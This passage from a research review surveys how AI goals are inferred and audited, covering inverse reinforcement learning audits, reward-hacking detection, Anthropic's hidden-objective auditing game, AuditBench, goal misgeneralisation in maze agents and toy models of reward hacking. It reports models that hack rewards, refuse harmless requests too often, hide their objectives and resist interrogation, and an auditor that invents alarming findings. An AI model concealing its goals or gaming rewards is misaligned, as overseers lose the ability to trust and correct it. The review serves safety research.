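The sum runs over the pairs in the round, p is the probability under the fitted reward that the expert's completion is preferred, and Δφ is the difference between the two completions on that weight's feature. None of the terms can be negative, so each round narrows the distribution or leaves it unchanged, whatever the pairs contain. If the labels "expert" and "baseline" were shuffled at random, the distribution would still narrow, around weights close to zero. It would probably narrow faster, because weights close to zero put p near one half, where p(1 − p) is largest.

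The change in width is also smaller than it looks. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers. If each number has its own weight, the fall from −196 to −897 means the typical bell curve became 16% narrower. Bou and colleagues count Llama-3.1-8B's −1,285 as a further improvement, but that total covers 4,096 weights. The larger model's typical bell curve is slightly wider, with a standard deviation of 0.85 compared with 0.80 for the smaller model.

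Splitting the data into rounds shouldn't matter, because Bayes' rule gives the same distribution whether the evidence arrives all at once or in five parts. If the single-round fit used all the pairs, the difference came from the approximation or from the longer fitting. If it used only a fifth of them, the narrowing reflects the extra data.

Even an exact distribution would cover only the rewards that the method allows. Suppose an expert had learned to avoid insults only when the prompt mentions a school. No reward that ignores the prompt can represent this, but with more pairs the distribution would still concentrate on the weights that fitted best. The observer who misjudged the discount factor in the corridor had a similar problem. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward is too restrictive for complex behaviour and that poor features can hide what matters.

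### Flagging prompts where the reward may be wrong

The second stage uses the distribution to find texts on which the inferred reward is unreliable. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested which signals could identify the affected outputs. The toxicity classifier did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.58. The average inferred reward scored 0.63 to 0.70, and the variance of the reward across the distribution scored 0.86 to 0.88. An auditor who kept only the best-fitting reward could not have computed this variance, which was the most useful signal.

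The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Bou and colleagues take this as confirmation that the method knows where its reward can't be trusted. The formula for the variance suggests a simpler reason:

variance of R = σ₁²φ₁² + σ₂²φ₂² + σ₃²φ₃² + …

The researchers rescaled the features so that each averages zero over the training texts. If the σs are similar, the sum is roughly proportional to the squared distance from an average training text, and a strong correlation follows almost automatically. Flagging unusual text is still useful, but it would miss a shortcut that was common in the training pairs. If the experts usually wrote shorter completions, the method might infer a reward for brevity with great confidence, although the classifier had never rewarded it.

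### Training a new model on the inferred reward

In the third stage, Bou and colleagues trained the baseline again, with the inferred reward in place of the classifier. Rewards from the second round onwards reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier did. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking. The model produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but don't continue the prompt.

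This is the most demanding of the three stages, because training pushes a model towards texts that neither the baseline nor the expert would have written. A reward can rank ordinary completions well and still give high scores to nonsense. Training used only the average of each distribution, so its width had no effect. The later rewards worked better because their average weights were better, so the result doesn't show that a narrower distribution prevents hacking.

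A successful third stage shows that the inferred reward can reproduce the effect of training. Bou and colleagues have the larger aim of verifying what language models are "truly trying to achieve", but their comparison with the classifier doesn't verify this, because the classifier is the specified reward. An expert that had learned to avoid conflict and another that had learned to avoid a long list of words might write much the same completions to these prompts, and the audit would then recover much the same reward from both.

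### Learning from the pairs that a reward gets wrong

Several of the same researchers tried to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on difficult pairs. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) call a pair a failure if the current reward ranks its two completions wrongly or scores them nearly equally. Their failure-aware method adds a second component to the reward and trains it only on failures, with a larger required gap between the two scores. Where toxicity labels are available, the method can also use them to find texts that the reward misjudges.

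They prove that demanding larger gaps leaves fewer rewards that satisfy every constraint. For a linear reward, this rules out rewards that are too small, but it doesn't rule out any ranking of outputs that the original constraints allowed. If a reward satisfies the original constraints, multiplying all its weights by a large enough number makes it satisfy the stricter ones too, because every gap grows in proportion. Any practical benefit has to come from cases where no reward can satisfy every pair, because then demanding larger gaps changes which mistakes the fitted reward makes.

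For each family of small models, Patel and colleagues collected 20,000 pairs from a baseline and a detoxified expert. They measured how well the inferred reward classified texts and used a version of the STARC distance to measure how far it was from the true reward. The results below are for Pythia-410M with a maximum-entropy method.

| Method | AUROC (higher is better) | STARC distance (lower is better) |
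|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version without labels is the best classifier but the furthest from the true reward. The paper's text describes its distance as the smallest, but the paper's own table contradicts this. A second fitting method gives the same pattern, with distances of 0.686 for the standard version, 0.669 with labels and 0.850 without. In any real audit the true reward is unknown, so an auditor could check only the classification and would choose the version least like the true reward.

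In a retraining test on another small model, the failure-aware reward reduced toxicity to about 6%, compared with 9% for a standard inferred reward and 4% for the true one. So extra emphasis on failures can make an inferred reward more useful for training, but any gain in accuracy depends on having labels.

### Looking for reward hacking inside an inferred reward

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a neural network instead of a weighted sum, and their reward takes the prompt into account. The network sees one response from the trained model among four from the baseline and learns to pick out the trained model's response. The method rests on an assumption about how training changes a model:

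trained model's probability ∝ baseline's probability × exp(reward / β)

Rearranging this gives

reward = β × log(trained model's probability / baseline's probability) + a constant for each prompt

So a response has a high reward if training made it more likely. Some reward satisfies this equation for almost any two models, so finding one is no more evidence of a goal here than it was for the twitching robot. Beigi and colleagues look only for a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact reward used in training.

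Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of pairwise choices. They then trained new models on the inferred rewards. A GPT-4 judge preferred the new models' answers to those of the original trained models 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. A method that copies the trained model without producing a separate reward did slightly better, at 49.6% compared with 48.1%, so the case for inferring a reward depends on what people can learn by examining it.

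Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They can then express each response's reward as a sum of contributions from these features. To find the features responsible for reward hacking, they take responses known to be hacked and look for features that contribute far more to the reward than usual. In models that had learned to write at excessive length, they found 22 such features, which they grouped into elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padding. In models that refused too many harmless requests, they found 19, including stock refusals and hedging.

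The contributions of these features distinguished hacked responses from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, while simple rules such as measuring length scored 0.58 to 0.79. Penalising the features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% without making the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. This is good evidence that the features correspond to something that drives the unwanted behaviour.

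The method is more limited as an audit. It needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like. The features also belong to the network that scores the responses, not to the language model that wrote them, so they show which properties of the text distinguish the trained model from its baseline. A model that pads its answers out of habit could produce the same 22 features as one that pads them because it expects a grader to like long answers.

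### A model with a hidden objective

In these experiments the researchers knew the answer, and the models weren't hiding anything. The AI company Anthropic set a harder test in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, it taught a version of its language model Claude about 52 fictional biases of reward models. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where it didn't belong, and to Python code with unconventionally styled variable names. The researchers trained the model to exploit such biases and then to conceal that it was doing so.

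Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and failed to discover the objective despite extensive efforts.

Inverse reinforcement learning might well have detected the model's habit of adding chocolate to recipes. A reward inferred by comparing the model's recipes with an earlier version's would favour chocolate and correctly predict more of it. But the auditors had to find out why the model added it. A reward with a separate bonus for exploiting each bias would explain the same outputs as a reward for whatever reward models are believed to like. The two rewards predict different behaviour only when the model meets a bias that it has read about but was never rewarded for exploiting.

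One successful technique did use the model's text. Researchers made the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. The concealment training had covered only the assistant's side of the conversation, and the messages the model wrote as the user sometimes revealed its objective. This is closer to having the model report its objective than to inferring the objective from behaviour, and it works only if the model can describe its objective and the concealment training has left a gap.

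The other techniques needed more access. Researchers used sparse autoencoders on the model and found features linked to its hidden objective that were active even during innocent requests. Searching the training data also helped. The three winning teams had both the weights and the data, so their success alone can't show which mattered more, and only one team had neither.

Later in 2025, Anthropic had AI agents play the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so the success rates may not hold for other models.

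The training data included invented documents that described the biases, so an auditor could find much of the answer there. If a real model picked up a similar objective by trial and error, its training data might contain nothing so explicit.

### The replication

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They first trained it on the invented documents. They then trained it on pairs of answers to favour the one that exploited more biases, leaving out five biases that the documents had described. Finally, they trained it to resist attempts to extract its objective.

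The model also became more likely to exploit the five biases that the second stage had left out. A general tendency to do what reward models supposedly like would explain this, but a list of separately rewarded habits wouldn't. Another test gave weaker support for such a tendency. The prompt included a news article that attributed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. The Llama model followed the preferences attributed to reward models only slightly more than those attributed to others, and the difference may have been due to chance. In a version built from Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. Researchers have since tested the motives of OpenAI's o3 by changing its beliefs about its grader.

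Before the final stage of training, an automated interrogator could get the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards, the model almost never revealed it, even when the interrogator was given the objective. Making the model write the user's messages, which had revealed relevant information in 1.2% of samples in the original study, no longer worked. Neither did having it complete a third-person description of the assistant, which had revealed relevant information in 11.4% of samples in that study.

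The researchers then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on the original Llama model. One feature was active when the model recommended films for no reason, added needless decimal places or urged users to vote. It was also active on the invented documents about reward models, which connects behaviours that look unrelated in the outputs and suggests the documents as their likely source. But in the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an auditor couldn't have read its meaning from a label.

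Sheshadri and colleagues knew the objective when they found the feature, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which describes a game about models that deliberately underperform, warns that the same limit applies to its own results, because a method's success after the auditors have learned the answer is weak evidence that it would have worked in a blind test.

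### Does an audit need access to the model's internals?

A larger comparison suggests that the case for relying on interpretability rather than outputs is more limited than the auditing game might imply. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator with different sets of tools then had ten guesses at each model's behaviour.

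The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI system to write many varied openings, which the model continued as plain text rather than as a chat assistant. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and were then trained not to confess, using the milder of two methods. On these models, the tools that examine or alter a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations instead (33.5% and 34.4%).

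The models in the auditing game had also learned from documents, which may partly explain why interpretability worked so well there. The two tests also require investigators to find different things. An investigator can identify flattery by reading enough flattering replies, and a correct guess doesn't have to include a motive. In the auditing game, anyone could see the recipes and the decimal places, and the hard part was finding what connected them.

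Automated audits can also raise false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an AI auditor for transcripts that seemed concerning, or for correctly naming a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings and to state conclusions it hadn't established. Comparing pairs of investigations gave a more robust reward, but the researchers also had to include models with no planted behaviour to keep false alarms rare.

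## Maze agents: one reward, different goals in new mazes

Someone who knows exactly which reward the developers used has an easier job than an auditor who must infer it, but still has to predict what the trained agent will do in a new environment. Knowing the reward is enough to predict this only if training included situations where different goals would have earned different scores.

In the video game CoinRun, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts at the far left of each level, avoids obstacles and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels like these and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the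 level. Going for the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, and the agents had learned to go right.

This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent out of distribution (in situations unlike those in training) competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant the reward to convey. The CoinRun agents kept their skills, since without them they would have got stuck or died. Their reward was also sound, but they scored badly on it, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which scored well on a badly chosen reward.

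Identifying what such an agent pursues takes further tests. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained this way got the moved coin on 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Most of those coins probably lay on the agent's route, so the result is weak evidence that it was pursuing them. Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end of the level permeable, to test whether their agent was heading for it. The agent ran straight through in all 114 cases. Yet its critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. The agent's behaviour and its critic's estimates therefore differed after the same training run, and neither matched the true source of reward, the coin.

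Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the general problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies in every situation available for training. They prove that if a training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in those situations, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is or which wrong goal to expect. Both depend on which of the equally rewarded goals real training methods tend to produce.

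### Red crosses and blue diamonds

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in 8-by-8 mazes. Each training maze contains one object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent sees the maze as an image and moves one square at a time. It gets +1 for reaching the object, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for every other step. Otherwise, the episode ends after 200 steps.

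If the object is always a red cross, the agent cannot learn from this reward whether the colour matters, the shape matters or both do. An agent that seeks anything red gets as much reward in training as one that seeks any cross.

There were 12 possible objects, in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then copied these agents and trained each copy for a second stage of 3 million steps, with one of the eight red or black objects as its goal. This produced 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108 agents.

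The test mazes contained two objects each. Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, bringing the total to 24 objects and 276 possible pairings. Each agent faced every pairing 100 times, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

Training didn't require the agents to choose consistently between two objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. The larger the gap between two scores, the more often the agent should choose the higher-scoring object. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairings and used them to predict the rest, a test that the utility function invented for the twitching robot could never pass. The predictions were correct about the preferred object 89.73%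 of the time, excluding near-ties and averaged over a larger set of nearly 300 agents.

Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. The agent trained only on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But the agent trained only on red diamonds had a strong preference for red and a weak one for diamonds. Of all the features, crosses influenced choices the most and black the least, perhaps because the maze walls were black too.

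Agents can also prefer colour to shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The two experiments used different mazes, objects and networks, any of which could explain the different results.

### The same final reward after different histories

Three of Brown and Young's agents finished their training on red crosses. In that last stage they had the same reward function and the same kind of maze, but they preferred different things afterwards.

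- The agent trained only on red crosses mainly wanted crosses.
- An agent trained first on blue diamonds also wanted crosses, but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds.
- An agent trained first on red diamonds wanted red objects even more than before, and cared much less about crosses than the agent that had never seen a diamond.

Someone who read only the final reward function would make the same prediction for all three. Two-stage agents also train for twice as long as one-stage agents, which could explain the differences. Brown and Young therefore compared two-stage agents whose first goals differed in one feature but whose training was otherwise the same. After both stages, agents were much more attracted to a feature if it had been part of their first goal, even when it was not part of their second.

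The agent trained first on red diamonds shows how an old preference can block a new one. When its goal changed to a red cross, going to red objects already earned the reward, so it had little reason to learn about crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. Once one signal reliably predicts food, an animal learns little about a second signal that appears alongside it. Brown and Young's training records fit this explanation. Agents' scores often fell sharply when their goals changed, but some didn't, because the new goal had a feature those agents already pursued.

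The order of the stages could matter too. When the two goals shared a feature, agents were often much less attracted to crosses if the cross came second. Reversing the order made little difference when the goals shared no features.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from a description of its training. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

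1. Each colour and shape has a value, calculated from the ten numbers. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and reaching no object has a value of 0.
2. Values determine choices. In a maze with objects A and B, the probability of reaching A first is exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1).
3. The simulation begins with the first training goal. With only that object in the maze, the probability p of reaching it is exp(v) / (exp(v) + 1). The ten numbers change in small steps that increase p + τh(p), where h(p) is a measure of randomness that is highest when p is one half. The constant τ allows for agents that never become perfect.
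4. The second stage starts from the numbers that the first one produced.
5. The researchers compare the predicted choices with the real ones and adjust the settings of the simulation, which are the same for every agent.

Most of these 57 settings determine how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the value of another.

In step 3, the goal's value rises until it equals 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the target is 1.43, at which the simulated agent reaches the object 81% of the time. Each stage closes the gap between the object's current value and this target:

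change in a feature's value = (1/τ − v) × (similarity of the feature to the goal) / (similarity of the goal to itself)

The similarities come from the fitted settings. For a red cross, two thirds of the gap goes to "cross" and one third to "red". For a red diamond, "red" gets slightly more than "diamond". Putting the fitted numbers into the formula, with all values starting at 0 for simplicity, gives these results for the three agents:

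| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | −0.08 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The values of "red" and "cross" add up to about 1.43 in every row, so the three simulated agents behave identically in the final training mazes. They behave differently when another object appears. Given a choice between a red cross and a blue diamond, the agent in the top row goes to the cross 69% of the time and the diamond 15%. The agent that trained on blue diamonds first goes to the cross 47% of the time and the diamond 41%.

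The table also shows why the third agent learned so little about crosses. It had already learned a value of 0.80 for "red" in the first stage, so the red cross's value was most of the way to the target when the second stage began.

### How good are the predictions?

To fit and test the method, Brown and Young trained another 190 agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward. They compared the full method with a version that ignored the order of the stages and another that used only the last stage.

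| Information about training | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| All stages, in order | 87.71% |
| All stages, order ignored | 87.10% |
| Last stage only | 77.28% |

The bottom row shows the best this kind of model can do with the final goal alone, even after learning from nearly 300 similar agents. Adding the earlier goal removes almost half of the remaining errors. Reward and training history together therefore predict choices that the reward alone doesn't. Knowing what the agent trained on helps far more than knowing the order, which adds less than one percentage point.

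These percentages come from the agents used to fit the settings, but the method also worked on other agents. Its average error, measured by how far predicted probabilities were from observed ones, rose only from 0.151 to 0.153. When fitted to one-stage agents alone, it predicted the two-stage agents with an error of 0.185. The last-stage version had an error of 0.264, and giving every outcome the same probability had an error of 0.378.

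Accuracy at identifying the preferred object falls to 79.03% for the full method and 71.69% for the last-stage version on a stricter measure that leaves out runs in which the agent reached neither object. The method also assumes that the value of a red cross is the value of red plus the value of a cross, which suits objects built from a colour and a shape but may not suit more complicated goals. The ten numbers summarise what an agent chooses, and Brown and Young didn't look for them inside the network.

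The experiments cover one kind of network, one learning algorithm and at most two stages of training. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, so some of the difference between any two agents may be due to chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, show how much chance can matter. They trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of Langosco and colleagues' maze with the yellow line. In one test, 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many went for the line and others for the gem.

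This happened because computers store an image's colours in separate red, green and blue channels, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and the green. Agents that had learned to find the line through the green channel would tend to prefer the green line, while those that used the red channel would tend to prefer the yellow gem. Either channel earned full reward, so the choice between them was arbitrary. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Nobody could have predicted that agent's preference from its reward and training goals, because the other 511 agents had the same ones.

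### When the answer is always A

Language models can learn the same sort of shortcut. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained several models by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model got the same reward for always choosing A as for solving the problems.

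On new questions with shuffled options, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model chose A 94% of the time. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family mostly kept solving the problems, so the shortcut didn't always destroy the ability to do the maths. One Qwen model worked out that the difference in price between two cartons of juice was 2 dollars, which was option D, and then answered A.

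"Choose A" is closer to a habit than to a goal in the everyday sense, but it extended well beyond maths. Mishra and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B whether to earn money by killing people or through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B. This was a single question, but the swap shows that the model chose by position, not content.

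The researchers then trained the models further on shuffled questions. Some models recovered, while others kept part of the habit, much as Brown and Young's agents kept preferences from their first stage. Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose the harmful option in 70% of samples when that option came first. Training can amplify whichever tendency a system begins with, so it is safer to include the revealing cases from the start.

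### Training on the mazes where the agent does worst

Adding revealing cases is easy when someone knows what the agent might be confusing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to find such cases automatically.

Ordinary training aims for the highest average return over a fixed mixture of mazes. Suppose a mouse gets 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner of 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can leave its behaviour unchanged. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes it meets later, and it gets no points in those mazes, it loses 0.9 points on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this in their first theorem.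 They show that when mazes that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one are rare enough in training, some almost optimal policies pursue the wrong goal after deployment.

Their alternative is *minimax regret* training. *Regret* is how much less return an agent gets in a maze than the best possible policy would. An adversary looks for the mixture of mazes with the highest regret, and the agent trains to minimise that maximum. If the mouse ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary can keep choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for it.

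The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum loses at most ε on any mixture of the available mazes. The agent can see the whole maze, so some policy acts optimally in every maze, with zero regret. A policy within ε of that one has a regret of at most ε in its worst maze, so its average regret over any mixture can't exceed ε either. Conversely, any policy within ε of optimal on every mixture is within ε of the minimax optimum.

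Real training methods can only approximate the adversary. One tested method stores mazes on which the agent seems to have high regret and trains on them again. ACCEL, a more advanced method, also makes random edits to these mazes. Both estimate regret by comparing the agent's current return in a maze with its highest return there so far. The researchers also tried an "oracle", which calculates the best possible return exactly.

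They tested the methods in three grid worlds and varied how many of the training mazes were revealing.

- **Cheese in the corner.** Ordinary training went wrong until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese and a dish usually share a square, so the mouse may learn to seek the dish. Ordinary training needed about 1% of mazes with the two apart.
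- **Keys and chests.** The mouse earns points for opening chests and needs a key for each. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it is worth collecting every key. In test mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, a mouse that still does so wastes time. Ordinary training again needed about 10% of mazes of the second kind.

ACCEL with the oracle did well in all three worlds as long as some mazes were revealing, even if only 1 in 100,000 were. But an oracle needs a program that can solve every maze, and hardly any real tasks have such a program. Without the oracle, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The agent rarely achieved a high return by luck in mazes with few chests, so its best recorded return there was too low. This made its regret look small, so the adversary chose other mazes.

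The methods also did poorly when revealing mazes were extremely rare, because they had few or none to store. When there were none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create some, for instance by moving the cheese. Some of the successful agents still failed to get the cheese in some positions.

The theorem also requires the reward to be correct in rare mazes, not just common ones. The cheese mazes meet this condition because the designers want the mouse to find the cheese wherever it is. But if someone trains an agent to reach red crosses without deciding whether a red ring should also earn reward, they can't calculate the agent's regret in a maze that contains only the ring.

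## A simple learner whose reward cannot tell motives apart

Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from earlier training, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents came to prefer different objects by chance. A learner with only three possible actions shows how both effects can arise. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, analysed such a learner in July 2026 to illustrate how a language model's tendencies before reinforcement learning could shape what it becomes afterwards.

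### Probability times advantage

The learner keeps one number, θ, for each action and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of action i = exp(θᵢ) / (sum of exp(θ) over all actions)

An action's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward under the current policy. If training follows the slope of the average reward, each step changes θ in proportion to

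update to θᵢ = probability of action i × advantage of action i

The probability appears because the learner gets feedback on an action only when it takes that action. Suppose two actions complete a task and earn a reward of 1, while a third fails and earns 0.

| Action | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 1 | +0.4 | +0.16 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1 | +0.4 | +0.08 |
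| Third | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.24 |

The first two actions are equally good, but the first gets twice the update because it comes up twice as often. If the learner adds these updates to its numbers in full, the probabilities become 0.47, 0.22 and 0.31. The first action was twice as likely as the second and is now 2.17 times as likely, which gives it a still larger share of the next update. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer effect, and proves that with very small steps the ratio never stops rising. Following the rule from the same start gives these figures:

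| Third action (fails) | First action | Second action | Ratio of first to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| 10% | 69% | 21% | 3.2 |
| 1% | 88% | 11% | 8 |

The second action earns full reward every time the learner tries it, but its probability falls by about half. An observer who assumed that the trained learner was Boltzmann-rational would wrongly infer that the first action earns more reward.

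The effect depends on the update rule. Some algorithms rescale the updates so that each θ changes by the advantage alone. Under these algorithms, the two good actions would get equal updates, so the first would stay exactly twice as likely as the second. Geodesic lists other ways of representing the policy among the questions it has yet to study.

### Luck in the first few attempts

Real training has to estimate the updates from a limited number of attempts. Geodesic's simulations compare each attempt with the others in a small group, much as the GRPO algorithm does in language model training. Suppose the two good actions each have a probability of 0.3, and a group of four attempts happens to contain the first action twice, the failing action twice and the second action not at all. The group's average reward is 0.5, so the first action's update is 2/4 × 0.5 = +0.25, while the second action's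 is zero. This breaks the tie and makes the first action more likely to appear in the next group.

Simulated learners that started equally likely to choose either of the two good actions ended with very different mixtures of them. Larger groups and smaller steps reduced these differences by bringing the estimates closer to the true averages.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) found a similar spread in a real language model. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts, mostly questions about the model itself, in the same order. The trained models all ended up somewhat different. Some claimed human-like feelings, one started using loyal Party slogans, and another said its own answers deserved full marks. The parallel is loose because Zhong let the model choose its own reward for each answer. Its scoring changed as the model changed, which would make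 the runs diverge even without the effect in Geodesic's model.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for how strategies compete when a language model learns from many prompts at once, and concludes that correct but less general strategies can receive a negative incentive. Geodesic's learner has a single task, so its second action never gets a negative update. The action falls behind only because its positive updates are smaller.

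### Two motives that earn the same reward

Geodesic then replaces the three actions with three "cognitive patterns", which can be desires, drives or motivations. Each pattern has some probability of completing the task in training, and that probability may differ out of distribution. The reward depends only on whether the task gets done, so a pattern's reward is the average reward of the behaviour it produces.

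| Motive | Starting share | Success in training | Success in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Wants to help the user | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Wants a high score | 20% | 90% | 10% |

The wish to help and the wish for a high score each earn 0.9 in training, so they compete just as the two good actions did. When the ineffective motive has shrunk to 1% of the influence, the wish to help has 88% and the wish for a high score has 11%. The system then succeeds 89% of the time in training and 80% in new situations.

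Swapping the starting shares of the two successful motives leaves the system's success rate unchanged at every moment of training, and it again finishes at 89%. But in new situations the system succeeds only 19% of the time. An engineer who watched only the reward could not tell the two runs apart. Geodesic's three runs, which began with different splits between an aligned and a misaligned motive, were also indistinguishable in training, but only the one that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well outside training.

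As with the CoinRun agents, it would help to include training tasks on which the two motives lead to different behaviour. If a tenth of the tasks were like this, a learner acting on the wish for a high score would receive an average reward of 0.82, while one acting on the wish to help would still receive 0.9. But training wouldn't necessarily make the learner favour the wish to help right away.

The shares can describe motives within a single model, which Geodesic treats as a weighted mixture, so a given action may have no single reason. Geodesic also cites Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who taught language models mixtures of behaviour and found that reinforcement learning could then change the mixtures much as the toy model predicts. The researchers created these competing tendencies deliberately, and it is unknown whether ordinary training produces tendencies that are as distinct.

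### When cheating pays better

In another version, the learner can attempt a task faithfully, hack it or fail. It can solve 80% of the tasks faithfully, so faithful attempts earn 0.8 on average. The hack always works and earns 1.0. The table shows the updates at three moments, assuming a 5% probability of hacking at each.

| Fails | Tries faithfully | Hacks | Update to faithful | Update to hack |
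|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 30% | 5% | +0.153 | +0.036 |
| 3% | 92% | 5% | +0.013 | +0.011 |
| 0% | 95% | 5% | −0.010 | +0.010 |

While the learner still fails often, any solution that works earns far more than the average reward, and the more common solution gains the most. Once failures have disappeared, the average reward is about 0.8, and only the hack earns more than that.

Geodesic found that a learner that starts equally likely to choose either solution moves towards the hack. If hacking starts rare enough, the learner learns the faithful solution first, but with continued training it turns sharply towards the hack. In the version with very small steps, it always eventually reaches the highest-reward solution. When the learner estimates updates from samples, even a start that looks safe carries some risk, because a few chance hacks early on can be reinforced, making further hacks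 more likely.

How much a good start protects the learner depends on when training stops and whether the learner ever happens to try the hack. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hacking and training involves 10,000 attempts, about 90% of runs will never include the hack. Many current language models probably finish training without learning some of the hacks their rewards would favour, because they never try them.

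The model leaves out a lot. It fixes the honest success rate at 80%, whereas a real system improves with practice. A system that learned to solve every task honestly would gain nothing from cheating. The model also has only one task, so a learner can't carry over what it learns to another. Geodesic says the toy models don't prove that language models will show the same effects.

### Is reward a goal or a cause?

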